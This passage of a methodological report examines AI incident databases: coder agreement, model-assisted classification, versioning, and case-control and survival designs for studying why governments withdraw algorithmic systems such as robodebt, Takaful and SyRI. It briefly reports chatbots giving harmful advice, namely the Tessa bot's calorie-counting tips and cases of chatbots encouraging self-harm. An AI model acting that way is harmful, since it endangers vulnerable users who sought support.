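| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | α 0.73 | Not tested |
| | Main failure | α 0.67 | Not tested |
| | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | κ 0.58 | Not tested |
| *The Quiet Path* | Work tasks involved | κ 0.89 | κ 0.76 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Match with a question on self-driving cars | κ 0.56 | κ 0.69 |
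| | Match with a question on chatbots | κ 0.68 | κ 0.81 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of ten types of harm | Weighted κ 0.31 | Varies by model |
| | Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted κ 0.56 | Varies by model |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Tags for security incidents | Overlap 0.71 | Overlap about 0.55 |

These figures are not directly comparable. The overlap in the last row is the share of all tags used that the coders had in common. It is not corrected for chance and comes from five incidents. The 0.89 measures agreement between two researchers checking a model's answers, which is easier than choosing from a list of 171 tasks, and seeing those answers may have swayed both in the same direction. The 0.31 matters most, because many readers of an incident database want to know how severe the harm was. Two experts with the same instructions and reports agreed only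 modestly on this.

Several of the best-known sources, including AIAAIC, the OECD's monitor, Redden and colleagues' study of 61 cancelled systems, and the CSET and GMF schemes hosted by the AI Incident Database, do not appear to have published any figure for agreement between coders. For CSET's harm taxonomy, two people coded every incident separately, colleagues reviewed the codes, and someone checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for at least one CSET annotator, so an outsider may still be able to calculate agreement. For GMF, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) gives a figure for uncertainty instead, reporting that coders marked 51 per cent of their labels for the first 41 incidents as only "potential".

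### Coding by language model

Coding by hand has not kept up with the number of incidents. CSET coded nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so more than four-fifths of today's database has no CSET codes. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify all of AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker originally worked.

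1. The model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, receives all the reports on an incident. It summarises them, lists the harms they mention, and assigns categories for the kind of risk and its cause.
2. A second request gives the model the list of harms without the articles, and the model rates the severity of each type of harm. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the articles had contributed to wrong ratings.
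3. The software stores the answers with a short justification for each one and a rating of how far the reports support them.

The tool also assigns a risk level under the EU AI Act. In early spot checks, its severity ratings seemed to differ from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 per cent of incidents. Mylius could often see from the justification what had gone wrong, which is a good reason to require one.

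The 2026 pilot checked the coding more formally. The two experts classified their ten incidents separately, then agreed on a joint answer for each, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight models' answers with the joint ones. On three of the five classification schemes, several models agreed with the joint answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. On the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models scored below zero, which means they agreed with the joint answers less than chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the models' explanations and proposed five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on every scheme.

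That result is weaker than it sounds because the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them. It plans to hold back a separate set for testing in future. The comparison also favours the models. Suppose two experts and a model each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The experts will agree with each other 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while the model will agree with a perfectly correct joint answer 80 per cent of the time. The model would seem to beat the experts even though all three were equally accurate.

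Mengesha and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the model as another coder and comparing it with each person. Their model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on whether an incident matched the whole question. It did much worse on one part of the self-driving question, whether the incident involved the right kind of harm. The average kappa there was 0.51 between the model and people, compared with 0.80 between people. They tested one model once, with three or four people per question, and call the exercise a sanity check.

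Even when agreement on which cases match is good, the total can be wrong. For 2025, the same model found 12 AIID incidents in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and estimated that these involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these conversations came from two entries that did not describe single events. One covered an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot personas on several platforms. A compiler who uses a model to fill in "people affected" should personally check the entries with the largest values, since one bad entry can outweigh all the others.

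A model can also give different answers when asked the same question again. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69 per cent. Running a model three times and having a person review the cases where its rating changes is a cheap safeguard. Several models can also vote, as in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which used three models on 6,639 incidents. Voting removes errors that only one model makes but keeps those that most of them share. The paper describes its results for 342 AIAAIC cases, which read like journalism, as less reliable than those for technical security notices.

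A model that passes a check on one kind of text may do worse on another. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, one model's agreement with a human (kappa) fell from 0.76 on reports by professionals to 0.47 on reports by machines. A compiler of government failures should therefore test a model on benefits and policing cases rather than rely on its record with chatbots. The database should label the model's codes as unreviewed until someone has reviewed them. According to ETO's *Documentation*, AGORA, a dataset of AI laws and policies, prominently flags machine-written summaries that nobody has checked.

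### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Coders can agree on what a source says even when the source is wrong or incomplete. The experts in the MIT pilot could use only the reports that the models received. If no reporter had asked whether a claimant lost their home, neither the experts nor the models could have recorded the loss, and their codes would still have matched. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the severity level "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so serious harm can get a low score if the news coverage leaves it out.

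Official sources can mislead everyone too. Coders who relied on the Ombudsman's 2017 view of robodebt would have had an excellent kappa.

Compilers can measure this kind of error in systems that first appeared in the news and later went through a court case or public inquiry. They can pick 20 such systems and have one person code them from the early articles and another from the later findings. If the early articles gave the wrong technique in six of the 20, users should be wary of the technique field in every record that rests on news alone. Cases that reach an inquiry are unusual, so the error rate is only a rough guide to the rest.

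### Versions and late additions

A database needs regular maintenance because its sources disappear and its cases develop. AIID copies the full text of each report into its records, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to preserve the wording rather than summarise or improve it. If converting a report to plain text might have damaged its content, editors should keep the original file where possible. Editors who use AI tools must also open the source behind every quotation, date and link the tools suggest.

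Anyone can download the complete AIID database as a snapshot, which stays fixed while the live site changes. Mengesha and colleagues' paper gives AIID's size as 1,460 incidents in one place and 1,405 in another, because its analysis used a snapshot. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of any snapshot they use, and advise editors to check the live page before changing a record.

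An organisation's total can change even if nobody adds an incident. When editors merge two entries for the same organisation, all the incidents move to the surviving entry, and the other entry's number redirects there. If AIID had separate entries for Australia's Department of Human Services and its successor, Services Australia, a merge could double the agency's count. Editors can't undo a merge with their ordinary tools, which is another reason to keep old snapshots.

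Late additions change the counts for past years, because databases usually file a case under the date of the event. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID's figures for earlier years are still being updated. Suppose compilers had recorded 40 cases from 2023 by January 2024, and another 20 from that year by January 2026. If they had also recorded 50 cases from 2025 by then, a chart would show a fall from 60 cases in 2023 to 50 in 2025, but the 2025 cases would have had much less time to come to light. Counting only cases recorded by the January after each year gives a rise from 40 to 50.

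This comparison requires each record to include both the date of the event and the date the record entered the database. Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves out the latest three months to give reports time to arrive, but public-sector cases can take longer. Los Angeles police, for example, announced that they had dropped the LASER program eight months after suspending it.

Changes to the codebook need version numbers too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They also note that constant revision makes years hard to compare. The simplest solution is to keep each incident's old code next to the new one. Language models make it practical to recode everything at once, and the MIT team plans to do so with its updated model and instructions. It should keep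 the old results available so that readers can tell whether a trend changed because of the incidents or because of the model.

### Replies, corrections and victims

Organisations named in a database should have a chance to answer. AIID added a form for this in December 2022. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) invited any organisation directly or indirectly involved in an incident to submit its own account, and promised public credit to companies that did. AIID's current guide uses "response" more broadly. It counts any concrete action taken because of an incident, such as an investigation, a refund or a court order, but not a general announcement about responsible AI.

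*From Incidents to Insights* found that only 48 of 962 AIID incidents, or 5 per cent, had reports tagged as responses, and some of those responses came from people other than the developer or deployer. Agencies can easily ignore a form on a website, so a compiler will probably get more replies by sending the draft record to the agency and its supplier with a few specific questions and a deadline of perhaps three weeks. The compiler can then publish the reply next to the entry, or note that none came. A reply is good evidence of the agency's position, but the agency should have to supply documents to get a fact changed.

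A database should record its corrections, for example in a public log that gives the date, the field, the old and new values, and the reason. AIID's editors can reclassify or remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, but they should not change what an incident covers without adding a note. A removed case should keep its number, with a line explaining the removal, because other people may already have counted it.

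Compilers should treat victims differently from agencies. Atherton and McGregor prefer a group description such as "elderly scam victims", and would name a person only when the name helps readers understand the event. It is reasonable to name Deanna Amato, who took the robodebt scheme to court, but not a claimant whose debt appeared in a local paper. The claimant's name is already public, but a database makes it much easier to find. Even without a name, a record that gives a small town, an exact date and an illness may identify someone.

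Snapshots make mistakes of this kind hard to reverse, because a compiler can delete a name from the live record but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The saved articles also contain names, so the public download should link to them rather than include their full text. Someone should also check the free-text fields for personal details before each release.

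## Comparing withdrawn systems with those still in use

The list of 61 cancelled government systems includes none that stayed in use, which limits what it can show about why governments cancel systems. For example, it cannot by itself test the common belief that journalists get harmful systems withdrawn. Redden and colleagues named a critical media investigation as a factor in 24 of the 61 cancellations (39 per cent), but we cannot tell whether that is high or low without knowing how often journalists also investigated systems that stayed in use.

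Social scientists call this problem selecting on the outcome. Researchers who study only cases where a result occurred can't see how often its supposed cause was present when the result didn't occur. The set of 91 abandoned systems that Chappidi and Singh found has the same limitation.

### What the 39 per cent could mean

An odds ratio shows how much the comparison depends on the missing figure. Among the cancelled systems, 24 had an investigation and 37 did not, so the odds of an investigation are 24 divided by 37, or 0.65. The odds ratio is this number divided by the same odds for surviving systems. A ratio of 1 means no association between investigation and cancellation, and a higher ratio means that investigations were more common among the cancelled systems.

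| Share of surviving systems that journalists investigated (invented) | Odds ratio | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | A strong association with withdrawal |
| 20% | 2.6 | A moderate association |
| 39% | 1 | No association |
| 60% | 0.4 | Investigated systems were likelier to survive |

The list is compatible with every row of the table. Five per cent is plausible if the systems still in use include everything a government runs, since most of those systems are obscure. If they include only systems that have visibly hurt people, the share must be a good deal higher.

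The pre-emptive bans also make the 61 a poor group to compare with systems still in use. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after putting them into use, 17 (55 per cent) had investigative or critical coverage. If 5 per cent of systems still in use had such coverage, the odds ratio would be about 23 instead of 12.

Redden and colleagues also used news coverage to find cases, which pushes the percentage up. Suppose governments withdrew 200 systems and journalists had investigated only 20 of them. A compiler finds 16 of those 20, because they were in the news, but only 25 of the other 180. Journalists had investigated 39 per cent of the 41 systems on the compiler's list, although the true share is 10 per cent. If journalists had also investigated 10 per cent of surviving systems, the true odds ratio would be 1, but the one calculated from the list would be 5.8.

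The coding also makes comparison difficult, because Redden and colleagues recorded whether an investigation contributed to a cancellation, and nobody can answer that for a system that is still running. A comparison needs a question that applies to both groups, such as whether a news outlet had published a critical investigation of the system by a certain date. By that measure, some of the 37 other cancelled systems might also count as investigated.

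### Drawing comparison systems from a register

A case-control design would work here. Medical researchers who study a rare disease often start with patients, choose similar people without the disease, and look back at what each group had done or encountered. For each withdrawn system, a compiler would pick two systems from an official register that were still running on the day it stopped, preferably in the same country and service. Coders would then search for news published about all three up to that day, using the same search terms and spending the same amount of time on each.

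Suppose journalists had investigated 16 of 40 withdrawn systems and 8 of 80 comparison systems. The odds ratio is (16/24) / (8/72), or 6. If we ignore the matching, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 16, so even a fairly large study would leave the size of the association uncertain.

The withdrawn systems should come from the register too. If the compiler takes them from news stories but takes the surviving systems from the register, the comparison will have the same inflated percentage as before. The Dutch register and the US federal inventory both mark some retired systems, so either could supply both groups. But most registered systems never make the news. If journalists had investigated 2 per cent of the entries, a sample of 40 withdrawn systems might contain only one they had investigated. It would then be better to start with 50 systems that journalists did investigate,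 match each with one they did not, and count how many in each group were still running three years later.

In either version, harm could still explain both the coverage and the withdrawal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems do serious harm. Journalists investigate 50 of the harmful systems and 40 of the others. Agencies withdraw half of the harmful systems and 5 per cent of the others, regardless of press coverage.

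| | Investigated | Withdrawn | Not investigated | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Other | 40 | 2 (5%) | 860 | 43 (5%) |
| All | 90 | 27 (30%) | 910 | 68 (7%) |

Agencies withdrew investigated systems four times as often as uninvestigated ones, although the investigations had no effect. In this example, comparing harmful systems only with other harmful ones removes the misleading difference. In practice, outsiders often learn how harmful a system was from the investigation itself, so a harmful system that nobody investigated is likely to be in the wrong row.

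### Counting the years a system survives

A system that is running today may stop next year, so calling it a survivor is provisional. In survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as withdrawal, the analyst counts the years the system has run so far and makes no assumption about how long it will last.

Suppose agencies withdrew two systems after two and four years, and three others are still running after three, six and ten. The withdrawn systems lasted three years on average, but that figure is misleading for the whole group because it excludes the three still running. The five systems have run for a combined 25 years with two withdrawals, a rate of 8 withdrawals per 100 system-years.

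This method can also handle coverage that begins after a system has been in use for some time. A system counts as uninvestigated until the first critical investigation appears, and as investigated from then on. Suppose there are 6 withdrawals in 300 uninvestigated system-years and 5 in 50 investigated ones. The rates are 2 and 10 per 100 system-years, so withdrawal is five times as frequent after an investigation. Now suppose an analyst instead classed each system as investigated or uninvestigated for its whole period of use. If the investigated systems had run for a total of 100 years before their first investigations, the rates would become 6 in 200 and 5 in 150, or 3 and about 3.3 per 100. The difference would nearly disappear because those 100 years had been wrongly counted as investigated.

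The calculation requires start dates, which agencies often don't publish. It also misses systems that agencies dropped before anyone outside heard of them, so systems in general appear to last longer than they do. A register that agencies had to fill in before launching a system would fix this.

### An early study that included survivors

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers reviewed every incident posted before 2024 in AIID, AIAAIC and Not My AI, a collection of Latin American cases. They also asked experts and ran extra searches for countries outside the West. From the qualifying cases, they chose ones that covered different fields and had enough public material for a dated timeline, and they stopped adding cases when new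 ones revealed no new themes.

Including systems still in use is an improvement, but the 60 per cent share that was abandoned is not a withdrawal rate. All 16 systems still in use had critics, and because the study chose well-documented cases, nearly all 40 probably had press coverage. With almost no uncriticised systems for comparison, the study can't show whether criticism gets systems withdrawn. Its counting rule also inflates the number abandoned, because a product that dozens of police departments use counts as abandoned once one of them drops it.

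The study is more useful for understanding what happens after criticism starts. Johnson and colleagues divide the process into six phases, which can repeat or come in a different order.

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People learn that a system exists or that it does harm | New York police's use of Clearview AI stayed out of public view for months |
| Diagnosis | Critics collect evidence | Home care nurses in Missouri filled in assessments to show how a planned formula would affect 1,200 patients |
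| Dissemination | Critics reach a wider audience | British students protested against exam grades set by algorithm |
| Dialogue | The owner answers, denies or ignores the criticism | Twitter promised to work on bias in its image-cropping tool |
| Decision | The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or a court or legislature bans it | Epic, a health software company, rebuilt its model for predicting sepsis |
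| Death | The owner deals with past decisions, and the technology may reappear elsewhere | A settlement in Idaho restored home care budgets that an algorithm had cut |

They also identify seven factors that seemed to speed up or slow down abandonment: whether people use the system themselves or an organisation uses it on them, perhaps without their knowledge; why the owner wanted the system; how many other processes depend on it; whether the owner announced it in advance; whether outsiders can test it; how visible the criticism is; and whether regulators or legislators are willing to act. They noticed these patterns by reading the cases closely and did not estimate how much each factor matters.

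Three of their timelines show how differently events can unfold.

| | Pittsburgh's policing pilot | Tessa | Takaful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | City government | National Eating Disorders Association, a US non-profit | Jordan's National Aid Fund |
| Purpose | Predict where crime would happen | Chat with people about eating and body image | Choose which poor families receive cash |
| Launch | February 2017 | February 2022 | May 2019 |
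| Criticism becomes public | After a research paper in October 2018 | May 2023 | June 2023, in a major report |
| Outcome | City announced in June 2020 that the pilot had ended | Owner announced the shutdown in May 2023 | Still in use |

In Pittsburgh, the public learned about the pilot 20 months after it began, from a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which had helped run it. Students there requested records. In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, they started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city replied that the pilot "has ended", and in September its council banned predictive policing. The timeline doesn't give an end date, so it can't show that the petition ended the pilot.

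Tessa had been running for 15 months when the radio network NPR reported that the association had dismissed its helpline staff, who had voted to unionise, and planned to direct people to the chatbot instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice about counting calories and losing weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying, then deleted the comment. Two days after the post, the association announced it would shut Tessa down.

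### Whether Takaful has changed

Takaful is still running, though under another name. In early 2022 the National Aid Fund merged it with an older scheme into the Unified Cash Transfer programme.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the fund first screens out households that fail basic conditions, then ranks the rest with an algorithm that uses 57 indicators of income and wealth. By October 2022, after complaints that the payments were "arbitrary and confusing", the fund had stopped using the algorithm to set how much each family received and was using it only to decide who qualified.

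The fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of indicators or their weights. Two years later, Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, published a version of the model with the fund's cooperation. It has 44 weights, so it does not match the 57 indicators one for one. It estimates a household's monthly income, and the fund then calculates

income per person = the higher of estimated and reported income / household size

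A household must be below 119.2 dinars per person to qualify. Suppose a family of five reports an income of 400 dinars, or 80 per person. If the model estimates 650 dinars, the fund uses 130 per person and the family gets nothing. Eleven further rules automatically exclude households, for instance if they own two or more vehicles.

The weights support some of what applicants had suspected. Mariam, a villager whose family lost its payments in 2022 and sometimes could not afford fuel for its car, told Human Rights Watch that "the car destroyed us". Owning a car has the largest positive weight in the published model, so it does more than any other item on the list to make a household look better off. Higher water and electricity bills also raise the estimate.

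Janz and Nimeh recommend ranking households on the model's estimate alone, with fewer exclusion rules. They also found that children in households receiving the money were more likely to be enrolled in school. This is evidence that the cash helps, but it doesn't show whether the formula chooses the right families.

The fund was revising the model in the summer of 2024. In November 2026 its director told a parliamentary committee that the formula has 57 indicators (Khaberni, *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية*, 2026). It had the same number in 2023, but the indicators or their weights may have changed since then. The director added that staff visit applicants at home and find about a third of those families entitled to help. Since April 2026 a separate programme has supported households with elderly, disabled or chronically ill members.

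Meanwhile the programme has grown, reaching 120,000 households in 2022 and, according to the fund's annual report as cited by Zawya, 198,868 in 2025. Some of the increase came from moving families from the older scheme. Human Rights Watch had urged the World Bank, which helped pay for Takaful, to stop financing algorithms that rank people by poverty. The Bank still finances social protection in Jordan. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that the Bank has paid $111 million of a planned $400 million under the current programme.

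A case record should show Takaful as changed and still in use. Recording it only as still in use would suggest that the fund had ignored every complaint.

### Governments and companies

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were generally withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use to make decisions about people. Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, within three days. A South Korean start-up withdrew its chatbot Lee-Luda after 20 days. By contrast, Arkansas took about three years to abandon an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care hours, and did so only after a state court invalidated it. Lawyers for people in a similar position in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

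The difference arises partly because anyone can test a public chatbot and post the result, while outsiders can't run a benefits model on invented claimants. A company can also switch off a chatbot without replacing it, but when the courts stopped the home care algorithms, officials had to find another way to assess everyone who needed care.

Ownership may matter less than whether people can see how the system affected them. In August 2020 the British authorities dropped an algorithm for setting A-level exam grades about a week after the results came out. It was a government system that students could not opt out of, but they all received their results on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Some company systems have lasted much longer despite critics' calls to stop them. One is RealPage's YieldStar, which recommends rents to landlords and which tenants never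 use directly.

The choice of cases probably exaggerates how much faster companies act than governments. All four chatbots among the 40 systems went offline, but many other chatbots have stayed online despite severe criticism. Including some of those would make companies look slower to act. A compiler comparing governments with platforms should at least separate systems that people use from systems used on them, and measure the time to withdrawal from the first public criticism rather than from launch.

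### Matching similar systems

Matching keeps some of these differences constant. Oregon's child welfare agency modelled its tool for screening reports of abuse and neglect on one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that such tools could worsen racial disparities. Oregon senator Ron Wyden contacted the state agency, and about two weeks after the story it decided to drop its tool. Johnson and colleagues record no such decision in Allegheny, although journalists and researchers had criticised its tool on similar grounds. Press criticism alone can't explain why Oregon stopped. The senator's questions may have contributed, or Allegheny may have had more invested in a tool it had pioneered.

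Benefit-fraud systems are harder to match. Michigan's MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records, and between 2013 and 2015 it automatically issued fraud findings when the two disagreed. The Dutch SyRI linked records from several agencies to flag people for investigation. The score that France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has used since about 2010 to decide which households to check is a reasonable comparison. It was still in use in October 2024, when 15 organisations asked the country's highest administrative court to stop it.

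| | MiDAS | SyRI | CNAF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A finding of fraud | A flag for investigators | A score that helps choose whom to check |
| Main documented problem | About 40,000 reported false accusations | A court found that it violated the right to privacy | Critics found that poverty and unemployment raised the score |
| Critical coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially from 2022 |
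| Legal action | Under way when the automatic findings stopped | A ruling in 2020 ended it | A challenge filed in 2024 |

Whether the French score counts as investigated depends on the date. In February 2020, when the court ruled against SyRI, the best-known investigations of the French score had not yet appeared. A compiler comparing the two systems then would probably find coverage of the Dutch one and little of the French one, which fits the idea that journalism gets systems withdrawn. By late 2024 the French score had faced two years of prominent criticism and was still in use, which counts against the idea that coverage is enough to get a system withdrawn.

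But the three systems also differ in country, legal system, purpose and age, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a lawsuit from that of the campaign and press coverage that came before it.

A mistake in a single record can spoil a comparison this small. Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of people, and that the Dutch government paid €30,000 to families wrongly accused because of an algorithm. These details seem to come from the separate childcare benefits scandal. Anyone who copied them would conclude that SyRI and MiDAS did much the same kind of harm.

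A closer match for SyRI would be a fraud model that a Dutch city was running in 2020, since both would face the same courts, national press and privacy law. The Dutch register may list one, but the compiler would have to check when it came into use.

### What a few cases can establish

Even without a comparison group, a researcher can look for evidence of cause within one case. In this method, called process tracing, the researcher starts with a dated timeline and works out what evidence to expect under each explanation. If the Associated Press story prompted Oregon's decision, emails from the following two weeks should mention it, and earlier ones should contain plans to continue. An earlier memo that set an end date would be strong evidence that the story was not the cause. A public records request might be enough to determine whether it was.

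The timeline is persuasive evidence that the viral screenshots led to Tessa's withdrawal, even without internal documents. The association had run the chatbot for 15 months and had just publicly defended it, then withdrew it within two days of the screenshots. A coincidence is possible but unlikely. However, one case doesn't show how often viral criticism gets a system withdrawn.

Small studies can also disprove general claims, since one clear exception is enough. The A-level case disproves the claim that public bodies can't drop a system quickly once people depend on its results. Takaful shows that a detailed, widely reported investigation is not always sufficient to get a system withdrawn. A list of withdrawals alone can test whether an investigation is necessary, because any withdrawal without one is an exception. A researcher could look for exceptions among the 37 cancellations for which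 Redden and colleagues did not name a media investigation as a factor, but would first have to check that there was no investigation.

Case studies also show how a failure happened, which an odds ratio can't. In Arkansas, nobody in the state could explain to one disabled man why the algorithm had cut his care hours. An agency can fix this inability to explain decisions before launch, however often such systems turn out to fail.

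Redden and colleagues' 12 detailed case studies all concern systems that governments stopped or decided not to use. A researcher adding a thirteenth should probably choose a system still in use, such as Allegheny's tool, and ask officials there why they kept it after Oregon dropped its own.

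## What the databases have been used to argue

People cite incident databases to support general claims: that AI does more harm each year, that automated systems often don't work, that governments should disclose which automated systems they use, and that companies keep quiet about risks. A list of failures is good evidence for some of these claims and poor evidence for others.

### Whether incidents are rising

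Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by a Stanford University institute, reports that the number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose 55 per cent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 in 2025, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI concludes that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

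In an article presenting its monitor as an evidence base for policy, the OECD argued for action on the grounds that incident reports were "increasing rapidly", though it was relying on "the little data that exist". It wrote that failing to deal with the risks could push democracies "to the breaking point".

AIID's count can rise even if AI systems become no more dangerous. Suppose people used AI 30 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, and the database recorded a 20 per cent larger share of harmful events. If each use was as risky as before, the count would rise from 233 to 233 × 1.3 × 1.2, or about 363. The actual count was 362. Both percentages are invented, but changes of this size would explain the whole rise.

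In this example, the number of harmful events really did grow by 30 per cent, because people used AI more. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire should care about that increase. Someone who wants to know whether AI has become riskier to use needs the harm per use, which stayed the same.

The extra reporting could come from editors as well as journalists. AIID depends on so few people that one editor with more time could noticeably raise the total. Atherton, its lead editor, told TIME magazine that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Atherton also said that news reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish the trend, because a count can be far too low every year and still rise while the true number falls.

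The agreement between AIID and the OECD's monitor adds little evidence, because both rely on news reports. If newspapers hire more AI reporters, both counts will probably go up.

The total also combines kinds of harm that have followed different trends. Using the MIT tracker's classification of AIID, Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents arising from how people interact with AI, such as delusions that chatbots encourage, rose. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

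Greater press attention alone probably can't explain an eightfold rise, since tools for making deepfakes also became much better and easier to get. But we can learn almost nothing about government systems from this growth. Reports of discrimination, the category closest to many public-sector cases, fell. That isn't good evidence of improvement, because reporters may have shifted their attention to deepfakes.

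The OECD uses a different measure on the monitor's own page, where it says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". This corrects for the growth of AI coverage, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. Suppose the monitor finds 300 incidents among 10,000 AI news events one year, and 450 among 20,000 the next. Incidents have risen by half, while their share has dropped from 3 to 2.25 per cent. The drop could mean that AI became safer, or only that newspapers published more stories about product launches and share prices.

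*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It then tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares grow, some rise and fall, and others decline. The paper presents these changes as shifts in media attention, which is sensible because a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents grows, if other themes grow faster.

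Classification errors can also add to the count as AI spreads. In May 2026 the monitor listed a Brazilian system that warned motorcyclists about risky riding and reduced accidents. Its language model labelled the case an "AI incident" on the grounds that preventing harm fitted the definition. Such success stories become more common as more organisations adopt AI, so even a constant error rate would produce a rising number of false incidents.

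The Stanford survey also includes a source that doesn't depend on the news, a poll of business leaders conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. In 2024, 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents, and the share was the same in 2025. Among these organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. Stanford HAI describes this as an increase, but the remaining share, which presumably includes organisations with more than five incidents, fell from 28 to 21 per cent. If these remaining organisations all had more than five incidents and averaged more than about nine, the average across all organisations reporting incidents went down. The poll also doesn't show whether companies had more incidents or got better at noticing them.

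### Systems that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that policy debates too often assumed AI systems worked. In their view, critics should have checked whether a system could do its job before asking whether it was fair or might be misused. They used recorded cases to describe several kinds of failure. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, some had engineering faults, some broke down once in use, and some never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

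Later work on government systems fits this argument. Redden and colleagues linked 31 of the 61 cancellations they studied to official doubts about effectiveness. They also cite tests by What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, which built models to predict risks to children and found no evidence that the models worked well. These tests are in one respect better evidence than the cancellations, because the centre did not select models that had already failed.

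A public-sector database needs to define what counts as working, and the useful test is whether the system did the job the agency used it for. Robodebt's software would have passed an engineer's test against its specification, because it correctly divided annual income by 26 as officials had asked, but the result couldn't show whether someone owed money.

It is much harder to say how often systems fail in this way, because the answer depends on which incidents are included. Allmendinger and colleagues classified 9,001 incidents from the three general databases. Safety problems, failures and limitations of the AI itself made up 13 per cent, and malicious use 43 per cent. When they kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator, the first share rose to 30 per cent and the second fell to 8 per cent. One reason is that many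 scams and deepfakes involve no identifiable company.

Since 2022, the general databases have recorded more cases in which the technology works, such as a cloned voice that persuades parents to pay a false ransom, so broken technology explains a smaller part of these databases than it once did. This doesn't weaken the argument about benefit formulas and risk scores, where the 61-system study and tests like Amsterdam's Smart Check are more relevant. But to show that these systems often don't work, someone would have to test a random sample of systems in use, including those with no complaints against them.

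### Registers and prior assessment

The 61-system study ends with ten recommendations, aimed mainly at government in the United Kingdom. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Recommendation | Main evidence in the study | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep public registers | The press revealed many systems that few people knew about | The public lacks basic information |
| Fund regulators and other oversight bodies | Official reviews contributed to 12 cancellations | Reviews can help stop a system |
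| Improve procurement | Indiana's contract tied it to a system that did not work | Bad contracts make failures harder to end |
| Require impact assessments | 31 systems stopped only after use | Agencies often acted late |
| Check legality in advance | Eight of ten legal challenges succeeded | Some agencies used unlawful systems |
| Make agencies prove that a system works | Officials doubted the effectiveness of 31 systems | Some agencies lacked good evidence before launch |
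| Involve the public | Boston dropped new school bus schedules after parents protested | Earlier consultation might have revealed the objections |
| Identify areas where people reject automation | Thirteen American cities banned facial recognition | Some communities want limits |
| Account for past failures | Fraud systems in Michigan and Australia did similar damage | Agencies can repeat one another's mistakes |
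| Adopt a "politics of care" | Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review | An agency can invite criticism and act on it |

The last recommendation is that agencies should take their time, consult the people affected and accept that those people may refuse. It is mostly a judgement about how government should behave, and counting cancellations can't prove or disprove it.

Part of Redden and colleagues' argument is that about half the systems were stopped pre-emptively, which they take as a sign of careful administration. But that half includes 18 bans or moratoriums, and they also report that years of campaigning preceded the cities' bans. Only the other 12 systems, a fifth of the list, could be cases where an agency investigated or tested its own system and decided to stop.

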